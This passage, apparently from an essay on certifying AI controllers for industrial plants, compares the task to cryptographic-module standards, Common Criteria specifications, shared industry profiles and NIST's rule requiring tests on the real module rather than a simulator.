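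A complete list of harms is harder to get than a complete list of a machine's parts, because an engineer has to buy and install each new part. The standards for cryptographic modules deal with this by setting the same 11 areas for every module. This makes modules comparable but leaves some attacks in an area with no requirements.

The Common Criteria require only a written statement of what the product should do and under which assumptions, and evaluators report the grade beside it. The plant's certificate could likewise read "10-bar limit, normal starting pressure, level 9 verifier". A regulator would then see that the specification covers only pressure, though she would still have to judge whether that is enough.

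Industry groups could also write shared profiles for AI controllers, listing the harms that any specification for a chemical plant has to cover. Many plants could use the same profile, which would give more people a reason to read it and object. But if the profile left out toxic gas, every controller graded against it could have the same gap, whatever its level.

The most useful precedent for the world model is NIST's rule that laboratories may not use an emulator or a simulator for operational tests of a cryptographic module, because nothing guarantees that the real module behaves the same way. They have to test the module itself, through the connections it will have in use. The plant's engineers can test the valve this way, but not the people who will walk across the car park over the next ten years.
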